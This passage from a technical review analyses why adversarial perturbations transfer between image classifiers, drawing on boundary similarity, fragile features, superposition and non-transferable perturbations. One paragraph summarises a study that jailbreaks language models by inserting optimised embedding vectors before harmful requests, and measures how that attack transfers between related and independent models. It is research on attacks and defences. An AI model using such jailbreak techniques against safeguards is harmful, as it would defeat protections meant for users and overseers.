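If a perturbation stops just past the source's boundary, it fools the target only if the target's boundary is closer to the image in that direction. The networks differ only by chance, so in a direction chosen independently of both, each boundary would be the closer one about half the time, and about half the examples would transfer. The actual rates are lower, probably because the attack searches for directions in which the source's boundary is unusually close, and the target's boundary need not be close in the same directions. A longer step can compensate for this, as it did when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their smallest perturbations.

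Close boundaries and a long perturbation lead to transfer only at inputs where the perturbation can reach the target's boundary. Whether it can depends heavily on the image. On MNIST, the share of targets that an example fooled had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across all examples, but an average of only 2 points among examples made from the same image. Probably only a few images are close to almost every network's boundary.

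Katzir and Elovici conclude that attackers can't predict whether a particular example will transfer, so transfer poses little threat from attackers who must avoid failure. One of their experiments supports this. When they ran the attack with identical settings on two source networks that differed only in their starting weights, the results often fooled different targets. But an attacker who uses the whole perturbation budget would do better than one who stops at the boundary. Their CIFAR-10 figures also suggest that transfer can be quite predictable. The share of targets fooled had a mean of 36% and a standard deviation of 45 points. With that mean, the standard deviation can't exceed 48 points, which it reaches only if every example fools all the targets or none. Most examples must therefore have been close to one extreme or the other, so an attacker who knew the target's design and training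 data could train a few copies and test each example on them. A standard deviation that high is also hard to reconcile with their remark that near-complete transfer was extremely rare.

### A proof about a single example

Katzir and Elovici also argue that boundaries explain transfer, but they make a narrower claim than Tramèr and colleagues. Let $x'$ be an adversarial example made from an input $x$. The source classifies $x$ and $x'$ differently, so one of its boundaries separates them. The example transfers exactly when the target also classifies them differently, so that one of the target's boundaries separates them too.

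The proof is correct, but it follows directly from the definition of a decision boundary. It applies to one example at a time and implies nothing about how often examples transfer. According to the similarity argument, transfer is common because the target's boundary tends to be near the source's across many inputs. Two models can have similar boundaries overall and still disagree about a particular $x'$, or have very different boundaries and both misclassify it.

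The proof also doesn't establish Katzir and Elovici's further claim that transfer depends only on the two models' boundaries, because it takes $x'$ as given. Attackers usually compute $x'$ from the source model's gradient, which the boundary alone doesn't determine. Wu and colleagues attacked VGG-13, an ImageNet network, and tested the resulting images on the closely related VGG-16. A one-step attack succeeded on 58.8% of images and a five-step attack on 90.7%, although the boundaries were the same in both tests. They also found that attacks transfer less well when the source model's gradient fluctuates sharply from point to point. Averaging the gradient over small random changes to the image improves transfer without moving either model's boundary.

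### Transfer that works better one way

Wu and colleagues object that similarity is symmetric but transfer isn't. If network A's boundary is close to network B's, then B's is equally close to A's, yet attacks made on A may fool B much more often than attacks made on B fool A. They tested six networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all six classified correctly, limiting perturbations to an $L_\infty$ norm of 15 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. The table shows how often their five-step attack fooled two of the networks.

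| Source | VGG-13 as target | DenseNet-121 as target |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.0% | 49.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 41.6% | 46.9% |
| VGG-13 | – | 15.9% |
| VGG-16 | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 58.7% | – |
| DenseNet-161 | 56.0% | 78.5% |

Attacks on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of images, but attacks on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 on only 15.9%. (Wu and colleagues' text gives 19.1% for the second figure, which is the result of the one-step attack.)

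The objection leaves out the direction of the attack. The distance between two boundaries is symmetric only along a fixed line, and swapping source and target changes the line because the attacker then follows the other model's gradient. Transfer can therefore be asymmetric even between two linear classifiers, although the angle between their boundaries is the same whichever is the source. In the earlier pair, with normals proportional to (1, 0.01) and (0.6, −0.8), the strongest $L_\infty$ attack on the first classifier never fools the second. The strongest attack on the second lowers the first coordinate by $\varepsilon$ and raises the other by the same amount. This reduces the first classifier's output by $0.99\varepsilon$, so the attack transfers once $\varepsilon$ is slightly larger than that classifier's margin.

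As with linear classifiers, transfer can also be one-sided because one model's boundary is closer to the inputs. This isn't the main reason in Wu and colleagues' data, since attacks crafted on the two ResNets fooled VGG-13 and DenseNet-121 at fairly similar rates. Attacks crafted on the VGG networks transferred poorly to other kinds of network. They fooled DenseNet-121 about a third as often as attacks from the ResNets did, so the difference seems to lie in the directions an attacker gets from the VGG networks.

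Close decision boundaries don't explain why adversarial examples made on some models transfer poorly. Wu and colleagues found that examples made on deeper and larger networks tend to transfer less well, which may matter here because VGG networks have unusually many parameters. On MNIST, one-step attacks made on a network with two hidden layers fooled a network with eight on 49.4% of images, while attacks made on the deeper network fooled the shallower one on 29.2%. Wu and colleagues say they don't fully understand why.

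A low transfer rate is weak evidence that the target is robust, because the rate also depends on the source. In the same data, DenseNet-121 withstood 84% of the attacks from VGG-13 but only 21% of those from DenseNet-161. Mamede and colleagues make the same point about deepfake detectors, where a low rate may mean only that the source and target are badly matched.

### Two models, two wrong answers

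Two models fooled by the same attack often make different mistakes, which we might not expect if their boundaries were similar. In Katzir and Elovici's MNIST experiment, 8% of attacks transferred, but only 2% produced the same wrong digit on both networks. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 36% and 23%. So when an attack fooled both networks, they agreed on the wrong answer about a quarter of the time on MNIST and nearly two thirds of the time on CIFAR-10.

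Two models with close boundaries can still give an adversarial example different wrong labels if the perturbed input ends up near a place where three classes meet. Suppose both models label a point "cat" when its first coordinate is below 1. Otherwise, the source labels it "dog" if its second coordinate is above −0.1 and "deer" if not, while the target uses a threshold of 0.1. Their boundaries are never more than 0.2 apart, but the source labels (1.5, 0) "dog" and the target labels it "deer".

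Still, such disagreements should be rare if all the boundaries are much closer together than the regions are wide. The MNIST result suggests that the boundaries between the wrong classes match less well than the boundary around the correct class. Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance at which a model's answer first changes, but not what it changes to, so their measurements can't show this difference.

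Two models could also agree on altered images without having similar boundaries elsewhere, if both assign most of those images to the same few classes. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports that as perturbations grew, a digit classifier labelled most of the altered images as 4s or 8s.

### Transfer between dissimilar models

Chen and Liu, in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), object that attacks also transfer when the source and target don't have similar boundaries. Their evidence is the experiment in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, where the target was a digit classifier run by MetaMind that was 94.97% accurate. The researchers trained one substitute from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits they had drawn themselves. The substitutes were only 81.20% and 67.00% accurate, but at an $L_\infty$ budget of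 0.3, the attacks computed on them fooled the target on 84.24% and 78.72% of images.

Low accuracy does show that the boundaries differ somewhere, since the second substitute must have disagreed with the target on more than a quarter of ordinary images. But the researchers had trained both substitutes to copy the target. They used the target to label their images, trained the substitute on those labels, shifted each image in the direction to which the substitute was most sensitive, and used the target to label the shifted images. They repeated this for six rounds to bring the substitute's boundaries closer to the target's. The perturbation budget was also large, so adversarial examples could land well past the substitute's boundary.

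The same paper has better evidence on whether a substitute's accuracy matters. It tests nine substitute designs against one locally trained digit classifier, and the more accurate substitutes were clearly better sources of transferable examples. The least accurate, at 68.99%, had a transfer rate of 47.03%, and the most accurate, at 82.81%, had a rate of 75.74%. Across all nine, the correlation between accuracy and transfer rate is 0.88, or 0.81 without the substitute that had the target's own design. The paper reports no strong correlation, but it bases this on three substitutes in a different test, on traffic signs.

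Chen and Liu also prove that attacks on an inaccurate source can transfer. They assume that natural inputs lie on a thin surface, or manifold, within the input space. Each model's output is a score that separates the two classes, multiplied by

$$\phi(x) = \frac{\alpha\delta - D(x)}{\alpha\delta + D(x)},$$

where $D(x)$ is the distance from the surface, $\delta$ is the budget and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. On the surface $\phi$ is 1. At distances greater than $\alpha\delta$ it is negative, which reverses the model's answer. If the classes are far enough apart, an attack on an input that the source has learned to classify can succeed only by leaving the surface, and it then fools the target as well. The source may be wrong about many other inputs.

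But both models have the same $\phi$, so both have a boundary at exactly the same distance from the surface. Chen and Liu have therefore proved that transfer doesn't require the boundaries to match everywhere, but not that it can happen where they differ.

Random forests are a better counterexample. Katzir and Elovici tested their MNIST adversarial examples on 100 random forests, each of which combines many decision trees. A tree divides the input space into boxes, so its boundaries probably look very different from those of a convolutional network. Yet the examples fooled the forests 74% of the time, compared with 8% for networks with the same architecture as the source. This is probably because the forests' boundaries are much closer to the images, so an attack that stops just past the source's boundary has already crossed the forest's, whatever their shapes.

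Adversarially trained sources raise a similar problem. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that slightly robust networks are better sources for attacks that aim at a particular wrong class than either ordinary or more robust ones, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations from adversarially trained models transfer more widely. If transfer depended on similar boundaries, these models should be worse sources, because adversarial training moves a model's boundary away from the images and so, presumably, away from an ordinary model's boundary. An attacker needs a direction in which the target's boundary is within reach. A source with a similar boundary usually provides one, but a source whose boundary is much farther out can too.

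### Fragile features in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look to the training data to explain why some models have close boundaries. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature $f$ is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label $y$, so that the average of $y f(x)$ is positive. It is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst change to each input that the budget allows. Many useful features are not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so models learn these features too, and two models trained on different samples of the same data are likely to learn similar ones.

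A two-dimensional version of the Gaussian model that Ilyas and colleagues analyse shows how this produces close boundaries. Suppose the two classes have means at (1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2), and that in both classes the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 0.1. The first coordinate alone gives the right answer about 84% of the time and the second about 98%, but a change of just over 0.2 reverses the second coordinate's answer at a typical input. The best classifier weights the two coordinates in the ratio 1 to 20. Its boundary is 0.25 from the class means, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses only the first coordinate. Two models fitted to separate large samples would both have nearly these weights, so an attack on one would almost always fool the other.

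In this example, the shared fragile feature causes the boundaries to be close. The two explanations of transfer are therefore compatible, because one describes where the boundaries are and the other explains why they are there.

Ilyas and colleagues built training sets out of adversarial examples to show that real networks use such features. They perturbed each image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it as that class, so every image looked mislabelled to a person. They trained new networks on these images and tested the networks on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

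| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, wrong class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, even though its accuracies are the lowest. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns to recognise dogs by their visible shape will classify real dogs as cats and do badly on the test. The new networks could only do well by learning from the small perturbations, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class. A second model would need such patterns to respond to the perturbations.

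Ilyas and colleagues tested transfer directly in a smaller experiment, training five network designs on perturbed images from a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often when given ordinary training instead. We would expect this if shared features cause transfer, but with only five designs, other differences between them could also explain the result. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that some adversarial perturbations don't use fragile features, and mention a set that was built not to transfer and that networks learn little from.

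*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the idea that these features belong to the data alone. It compares supervised learning, which uses labels, with three methods that don't: contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion models. Fragile features useful to models trained in one way were not useful to models trained in another, and attacks hardly transferred between them. All four kinds of training can use the same images, so the training objective must help determine which features a model learns. This weakens the claim that fragile features are useful to any model, but it fits the idea that attacks transfer between models that have learned the same features.

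The idea may also explain why robust models are good sources of transferable attacks. An ordinary network may depend on a few very fragile features that another network lacks. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* proposes that attacks on slightly robust networks manipulate many features at once, so some of them are likely to matter to the target. In *Defense That Attacks*, pictures of the image regions that influence a DenseNet-121 show that an ordinary version relied on small, localised areas, while an adversarially trained one responded to more general features. The pictures give this explanation some support, but they don't show that these features make the attacks transfer.

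### Features in superposition

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, offer a more specific reason why two networks might have the same weaknesses. A network often has to represent more features than it has internal dimensions, which is called superposition. It can't give each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others, so evidence for one feature also slightly raises or lowers the network's reading of others. An attacker can exploit this by slightly changing many features so that the side effects add up.

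They study it in a toy task whose input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, mostly zeros, divided into one block per class. The correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum, so one can always check whether a perturbation has changed the correct class. Each network is linear. A matrix $W_e$ compresses the input into $m$ internal dimensions, fewer than the number of classes, and each class $c$ has a vector $w_c$ that turns the compressed input into a score. In one version, seven classes share two dimensions. The networks are more than 95% accurate.

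The difference between the scores of classes $k$ and $j$ is

$$(w_k - w_j) \cdot W_e x = \bigl(W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)\bigr) \cdot x.$$

The most effective $L_2$ attack on this difference therefore follows $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$. Projected gradient attacks on the trained networks closely matched this direction, with cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every change big enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

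Stevinson and colleagues then varied how the inputs for different classes occur together in the training data. In the "global" condition, the classes form a ring, and neighbours tend to be active at the same time. In the "paired" condition, each class is linked to one other class. In the last condition, all inputs are independent. For each condition, they compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

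| Correlations in the training data | Similarity of the class vectors' arrangement | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.92 | 98% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 33% |
| None | 0.18 | 5% |

The similarity column gives the correlation between two networks' angles between class vectors, for six classes in two dimensions. When certain classes often occur together, training arranges their vectors to interfere as little as possible, and global correlations almost fully determine that arrangement. With independent inputs, many arrangements work equally well, so each network learns its own arrangement.

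The 5% result is strong evidence against the first step of the similarity argument. These networks had the same task, design and data source, and all were accurate and vulnerable to attack, but attacks on one rarely fooled another.

Stevinson and colleagues attribute transfer to shared feature geometry, but in this task that is hard to distinguish from shared boundaries. The optimal attack direction, $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$, is the normal of the boundary between the two classes in input space, so similar attacks and similar boundaries are the same thing here, as they are for any two linear classifiers. They also prove that two networks have the same optimal attacks if a rotation $Q$ turns one's internal representation into the other's. But the rotation applies to both $W_e$ and the class vectors, so it cancels out. The two networks therefore give identical scores on every input, which is enough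 to guarantee that they have the same adversarial examples. The paper's new contribution is to link correlations in the data to the position of the boundaries.

It is less clear how far this link extends to real images. In vision transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with the last layer reduced to between two and ten dimensions, the arrangement of the ten classes was similar from run to run, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, the arrangement varied randomly between runs. In that case, the account would give no particular reason to expect transfer, although many practical systems start from pretrained networks. The researchers also stress that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

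### Attacks on inputs and on representations

Two models can also have identical boundaries but very different internal representations. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use this to distinguish attacks on the input from attacks on the representation. In their example, one model is $f(x) = w \cdot \varphi(x)$, where $\varphi(x)$ is its representation of the input. A second model has representation $Q^{-1}\varphi(x)$ and weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so the models give the same output for every input, and every attack on the input transfers perfectly.

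This covers more cases than Stevinson and colleagues' proposition, because $Q$ can stretch the representation as well as rotate it. Stretching changes the angles between features, so two models can have the same adversarial examples without having the same feature geometry.

An attacker who could change the representation directly, by adding a vector $r$ to $\varphi(x)$, would change the first model's output by $w \cdot r$ and the second's by $w \cdot Qr$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best attack on the first model has an average effect of zero on the second, and the effect is typically about $1/\sqrt{H}$ as large as on the first. With 512 dimensions that is about 4%, and half the time the attack pushes the second model further toward the correct answer.

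Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in trained networks. They trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, varying only the random seed. For 20 images of one class, they searched for a single perturbation that would make the networks classify the images as another chosen class. Input perturbations worked almost as well on new networks as on the networks used to compute them. Perturbations of an internal layer worked much less well on new networks, and transferred best at the first layer, where the representations have had the least chance to diverge. The $L_\infty$ budgets were very large, from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1.0 lets an attacker replace the whole image, so some of the transfer of input perturbations may come from patterns that actually look like the chosen class.

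Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, using an attack that inserts 80 artificial word vectors before a harmful request to make the model comply. The vectors bypass the text, so the researchers count them as part of the representation. The vectors mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models, whose representations of the same text had an average cosine similarity below 0.05. They often transferred among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, created by further training on three datasets, where the average cosine similarity was above 0.9.

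A second similarity measure, centered kernel alignment, separated the two groups less well. It was above 0.99 for the 13 related versions but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. This is expected because the measure ignores rotations, and a rotation is enough to stop an attack on the representation from transferring.

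## Accurate models whose adversarial perturbations do not transfer

Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks were accurate but not robust, and attacks on one rarely fooled another when the training inputs were independent. This contradicts the hypothesis that attacks transfer between any two models that are accurate on a task but not robust. Tramèr and colleagues, who set out to test that hypothesis, had already found a counterexample by altering handwritten digits.

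### Models that read different inputs

The simplest way to prevent transfer is to give two models different inputs, such as the left half of each image to one and the right half to the other. The left-half model's gradient is zero on the right half of the image, so a gradient-based attack on that model changes only pixels on the left. The right-half model's output therefore stays exactly the same, regardless of the perturbation budget or the models' complexity.

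A shared perturbation still exists if each model has an adversarial perturbation, because an attacker who knows both models can apply the two changes together. Under an $L_\infty$ constraint, this does not require a larger budget. Under an $L_2$ constraint, changes of lengths $c_1$ and $c_2$ combine into one of length $\sqrt{c_1^2 + c_2^2}$.

Tramèr and colleagues use this kind of split as a thought experiment and expect that attacks computed on a third model, trained on the whole input, would still fool both models. We can check this for linear models. If each half-image model has a margin of 1 and the third model gives their outputs equal weight, the third model's margin is 1.41. The shortest attack on the third model moves the input by 1 towards each of the other two boundaries, so an attack just long enough to fool it also fools both of the others. So hiding half the input from each model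 doesn't protect either of them from an attacker who trains on all of it.

Perdomo and Singer's support vector machines come close to this arrangement on real digits, since they relied on mostly different pixels. But such cases provide little evidence about the hypothesis, because models that use different inputs are almost solving different tasks. Tramèr and colleagues therefore looked for two models that use the same input but whose adversarial examples do not transfer to each other.

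### Digits with an extra clue

The experiment started with a linear and a quadratic model trained to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and fast gradient attacks with an $L_2$ size of 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues then allowed pixels to take negative values and altered two pixels near the centre of every image. In each 3 the two pixels have opposite signs, and in each 7 they are either both positive or both negative. They call this an XOR artifact, after the logical operation that tests whether two values differ.

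A linear model can't use the artifact, because each pixel on its own is positive about as often in 3s as in 7s. The quadratic model can multiply the two pixels, and the sign of their product always gives the correct label. The class-mean shift doesn't affect that sign, because the artifact changes how the two pixels vary together but leaves their averages the same in both classes.

Both models were still easy to fool after retraining on the altered images. Fast gradient attacks fooled the linear model, and a change to the central pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack transferred. Tramèr and colleagues describe the second attack as flipping the signs of both central pixels. They must mean one, because flipping both leaves the product of the two pixels unchanged.

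### The same example with three numbers

We can reproduce the result with inputs of only three numbers, $(u, a, b)$. The label equals $u$, and it also equals the sign of the product $ab$. Class +1 contains (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1), and class −1 contains (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1).

The linear classifier with the largest margin outputs the sign of $u$. The quadratic models that Tramèr and colleagues used have the form $x^\top A x + b_0$. This form has no linear terms, and $u^2$ is 1 for every input, so these models can't classify the inputs from $u$ alone. The natural quadratic classifier outputs the sign of $ab$. Both classifiers label all four inputs correctly. The table shows what happens when an attacker changes the input (1, 1, 1).

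| Change to (1, 1, 1) | $L_2$ size | Linear output, $u$ | Quadratic output, $ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack on the linear model: (−1.1, 0, 0) | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Gradient step on the quadratic model: (0, −1.1, −1.1) | 1.56 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Shortest kind of attack on the quadratic model: (0, −1.1, 0) | 1.1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Both successful attacks together: (−1.1, −1.1, 0) | 1.56 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

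The gradient of $ab$ at this input is (0, 1, 1), so gradient steps lower $a$ and $b$ equally until both become negative. The product falls to zero and then rises again without becoming negative. To make it negative, the attacker has to break the symmetry by changing only one of the two numbers.

Neither successful attack transfers when it is lengthened, because each changes only numbers that the other model ignores. The perturbation in the last row, however, fools both models. As with classifiers A and B, a shared perturbation exists under an $L_\infty$ budget of 1.1 or under any $L_2$ budget above 1.41. The example therefore refutes the claim that attacks on accurate, fragile models always transfer, but not the claim that such models have shared perturbations.

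Transfer fails completely only when neither model uses the other's feature, so the failure is also easy to undo. With an added linear term, the quadratic model might learn to output the sign of $u + ab$. Its shortest attack from (1, 1, 1) then lowers $u$ and either $a$ or $b$ by just over 1 each, which also fools the linear model. An attack on the linear model also fools the quadratic one if the attack is longer than 2.

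This makes the experiment on digits more surprising than the three-number version. Before the change, the quadratic model classified 3s and 7s well from their shapes. Afterward, although it could still have used the shapes, it depended on the artifact so heavily that altering the artifact alone fooled it.

An attacker's obvious response is to train a quadratic source model too, which would learn the same artifact. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that an attacker who can query a target often enough to copy it closely can attack it whenever the target has adversarial perturbations of its own. They leave open whether any real dataset contains artifacts like this one that only some types of model can use.

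### A theorem about shared perturbations

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove what looks like the opposite result, that any two accurate classifiers have shared perturbations for most inputs. They describe it as a theorem on transferability, but it concerns only whether such perturbations exist. It rests on four assumptions:

- A generator $g$ produces each image from a latent vector $z$, a list of $d$ independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution.
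- The generator is smooth, meaning that moving $z$ by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $\omega(t)$, where $\omega$ is an increasing function.
- The two classifiers disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of the generated images. Two classifiers that each have an error rate of at most $\delta/2$ always meet this condition.
- The first classifier assigns at most a share $\tfrac{1}{2} - \delta$ of the images to any one class.

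Then the share of images for which some perturbation of size at most $\eta$ changes both classifiers' answers is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2} - 2\delta.$$

If moving $z$ by $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$, then $\omega^{-1}(\eta)$ is $\eta/L$. For perturbations of size $2L$, the bound is about 83% minus $2\delta$. For two classifiers with error rates of 1% each, the bound guarantees a shared perturbation for at least 79% of images.

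With only two classes, the last assumption forces $\delta$ to be zero, because the classifier's two shares add up to 1 and neither can exceed ½. The theorem as stated therefore covers a task such as 3s against 7s only if the two classifiers agree on essentially every generated image. Fawzi and colleagues note that they chose this assumption to keep the statement simple and that a more general version is easy to derive.

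The proof uses a fact about the normal distribution in any number of dimensions. If a region has at least half of the probability, then the points inside it or within a distance of 2 from it have at least 97.7%. For one class, say "cat", the region is the set of latent vectors whose images neither classifier labels "cat". By the last assumption, this region has at least half of the probability. Most of the remaining latent vectors must then lie close to it, and moving them into it changes both classifiers' labels. The final term, $2\delta$, accounts for images on which the classifiers disagreed from the start.

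A distance of 2 can be small when the latent dimension $d$ is large, because a latent vector typically has length about $\sqrt{d}$. The distance is about 20% of that length when $d = 100$ and 2% when $d = 10{,}000$.

### Why both results can be true

The theorem and the altered digits don't conflict, because the theorem's perturbation depends on both classifiers, and an attacker who has only the source model may never try it. The three-number example shows both results if we give it a smooth generator. We draw $a$ and $b$ from the standard normal distribution. Let $u$ have the smaller of their absolute values and the sign of their product. The linear classifier still outputs the sign of $u$ and the quadratic one the sign of $ab$, so they agree on every input, and the two classes are equally common. The input moves at most $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as the latent vector, so all four assumptions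 hold with $L = \sqrt{2}$ and $\delta = 0$.

The theorem then guarantees that at least 83% of inputs have a shared perturbation of length 2.83 or less. Each model's boundary is at a distance $|u|$ from the input, and fooling both models takes a perturbation of length $\sqrt{2}\,|u|$. This is below 2.83 whenever $|u|$ is below 2, so the true share is the 99.8% of inputs with $|u|$ in that range. Even so, the shortest attack on either model never fools the other, however much it is lengthened.

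The same example exposes a weakness in the theorem. The shortest shared perturbation of the input (0.5, 0.5, 2) leads to a point just past (0, 0, 2), such as (−0.01, −0.01, 2). The generator can also produce that point, which belongs to the other class, so both models are arguably right to change their answers. The proof always ends at an image that the generator can produce and that two accurate classifiers both put in another class, and such an image will usually belong to that class. The perturbation is adversarial in the usual sense only if it is too small for a person to notice.

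Fawzi and colleagues argue that if natural images came from a smooth generator with very many latent dimensions, small perturbations would fool people as well as machines.

Their measurements suggest that the theorem doesn't explain the perturbations seen in practice. They trained a generator with 100 latent dimensions on CIFAR-10 and computed the corresponding bound for a single classifier. Under this bound, a perturbation no larger than 10% of a typical image's norm will change the answer for a quarter of images. The measured size was about 0.02% on two ordinary networks and 0.2% on an adversarially trained one, so these networks are 50 to 500 times more fragile than the bound requires. Smoothness might make large shared perturbations unavoidable, but something else, such as fragile features that both networks have learned, must explain the tiny ones.

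### Perturbations built not to transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, shows that ordinary networks trained on natural photographs also have adversarial perturbations that don't transfer, if an attacker looks for them. He trained a source network on CIFAR-10 and ten more networks of the same design, a ResNet-18, from different random starting weights. He then searched for a perturbation that lowers

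$$J_{\text{source}}(x, \text{chosen wrong class}) + \text{average of } J_i(x, \text{correct class}),$$

where $J_i$ is the loss of the $i$-th of the ten extra networks. The first term pushes the source towards a chosen wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten networks correct. He tested the results on a new ResNet-18 that had played no part in the search.

| Attack | Budget | Source gives the chosen wrong class | New network gives the same wrong class |
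|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary projected gradient | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's version | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary projected gradient | $L_2$, 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's version | $L_2$, 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The last column counts only cases in which the new network chose the intended class, so it omits any other mistakes the network made. But the drop is far too large for those mistakes alone to explain.

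Linear classifiers help explain these perturbations. When the normals of two linear classifiers are at an angle $\theta$, an attacker can cross the source's boundary while moving parallel to the target's, by taking a step $1/\sin\theta$ times as long as the shortest attack on the source. At 30° the step is twice as long. Nakkiran's $L_2$ budget was ten times what Paiton and colleagues needed to fool an ordinary network on almost every image, so it was large enough to allow such longer steps. We should therefore expect pairs of networks to have both shared and unshared perturbations around the same image.

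Nakkiran also tested whether other networks could learn anything from these perturbations. He repeated an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues that perturbs every training image towards the next class in the list and labels it as that class. With ordinary $L_\infty$ perturbations, a network trained on these images classified 23.7% of normal test images correctly. With the perturbations built not to transfer, accuracy was 2.5%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. This second network gave the "next" class for 75.9% of normal test images, which shows that it had learned what the images visibly show. The $L_2$ results were similar, with accuracies of 33.2% and 2.8%.

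In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that some adversarial examples are quirks of one model. They argue that the result strengthens the link between transfer and features in the data, because other networks also learn nothing from the perturbations that don't transfer. The argument is reasonable, but the two findings aren't independent. Nakkiran chose perturbations that don't affect ten ResNet-18s, so it isn't surprising that another ResNet-18 trained on them learned little from them.

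These results count against the hypothesis only in its most literal form. The networks were accurate and fragile, and ordinary attacks on them transferred well, as the hypothesis predicts. Attacks failed to transfer only when the attacker tried to prevent transfer, which a real attacker has no reason to do. The experiment shows that transfer depends on how the attacker searches for a perturbation, as well as on the two models.

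Nakkiran adds a case in which the data contain no fragile features. Each image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand an $L_\infty$ perturbation of 0.9 on this task. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 images until it memorised nearly every label, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost all test images after a perturbation of 0.01. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data. Two networks trained on separate samples would memorise different wrong labels, so attacks might transfer poorly between them, but Nakkiran didn't test this.

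### Telling the two kinds of perturbation apart

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial perturbations are specific to one model. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measures how often ordinary attacks produce such perturbations, which it calls adversarial bugs to distinguish them from perturbations that add or remove features of the data.

Crawford and colleagues' first test uses random changes to the training images, such as flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts. A network trained with these changes should rely on features that survive them. The team made two sets of adversarial images at an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255, one with an ordinary attack and one with Nakkiran's method, and applied the same random changes to both.

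| Adversarial images | Still given the chosen wrong class after the random changes | Given the correct class again |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Built not to transfer | 3.9% | 85.7% |

A likely reason is that a network given a slightly rotated image behaves like a slightly different network. A perturbation that depends on the exact position of one model's decision boundary stops working when either the model or the image changes a little.

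For attacks in general, Crawford and colleagues use four other networks of the same design, trained from different starting weights. They average the four networks' outputs, measure how much the average changes when the perturbation is added, and divide this change by the typical difference between natural images of the two classes involved. A score near 0 means the other networks hardly respond, and a score of 1 means they respond as strongly as they would to a real change of class.

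On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the budget most researchers use on CIFAR-10. At that budget, an ordinary attack therefore almost never produces a perturbation that has little effect on the other networks.

The figures for small budgets are harder to interpret because the score depends on both the length and the direction of a perturbation. Some of the "bugs" at 1/255 may be short steps in a shared direction, like Szegedy and colleagues' smallest perturbations, which transferred much better once enlarged. The test with random changes is better evidence of two distinct kinds of perturbation, since both sets of images had the same large budget.

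The training method also affects the share of low-scoring attacks. When Crawford and colleagues trained a network with sharpness-aware minimisation, that share fell from 64.3% to 27.8% at 1/255. The same kind of optimiser made Somepalli and colleagues' networks agree more often, so perhaps the share fell because more similar boundaries leave less room for a perturbation that fools only one network.

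### Ensembles trained to have different weaknesses

A defender might train several networks to have weaknesses that differ as much as possible, then average their outputs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, do this for ensembles of small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. They slightly alter an image of, say, a dog until one hidden layer of the first network responds to it almost as it does to an image from another class, such as a cat. They then train the other networks to label the altered image "dog". They repeat this with each network in turn, so every network learns to ignore patterns that mislead the others.

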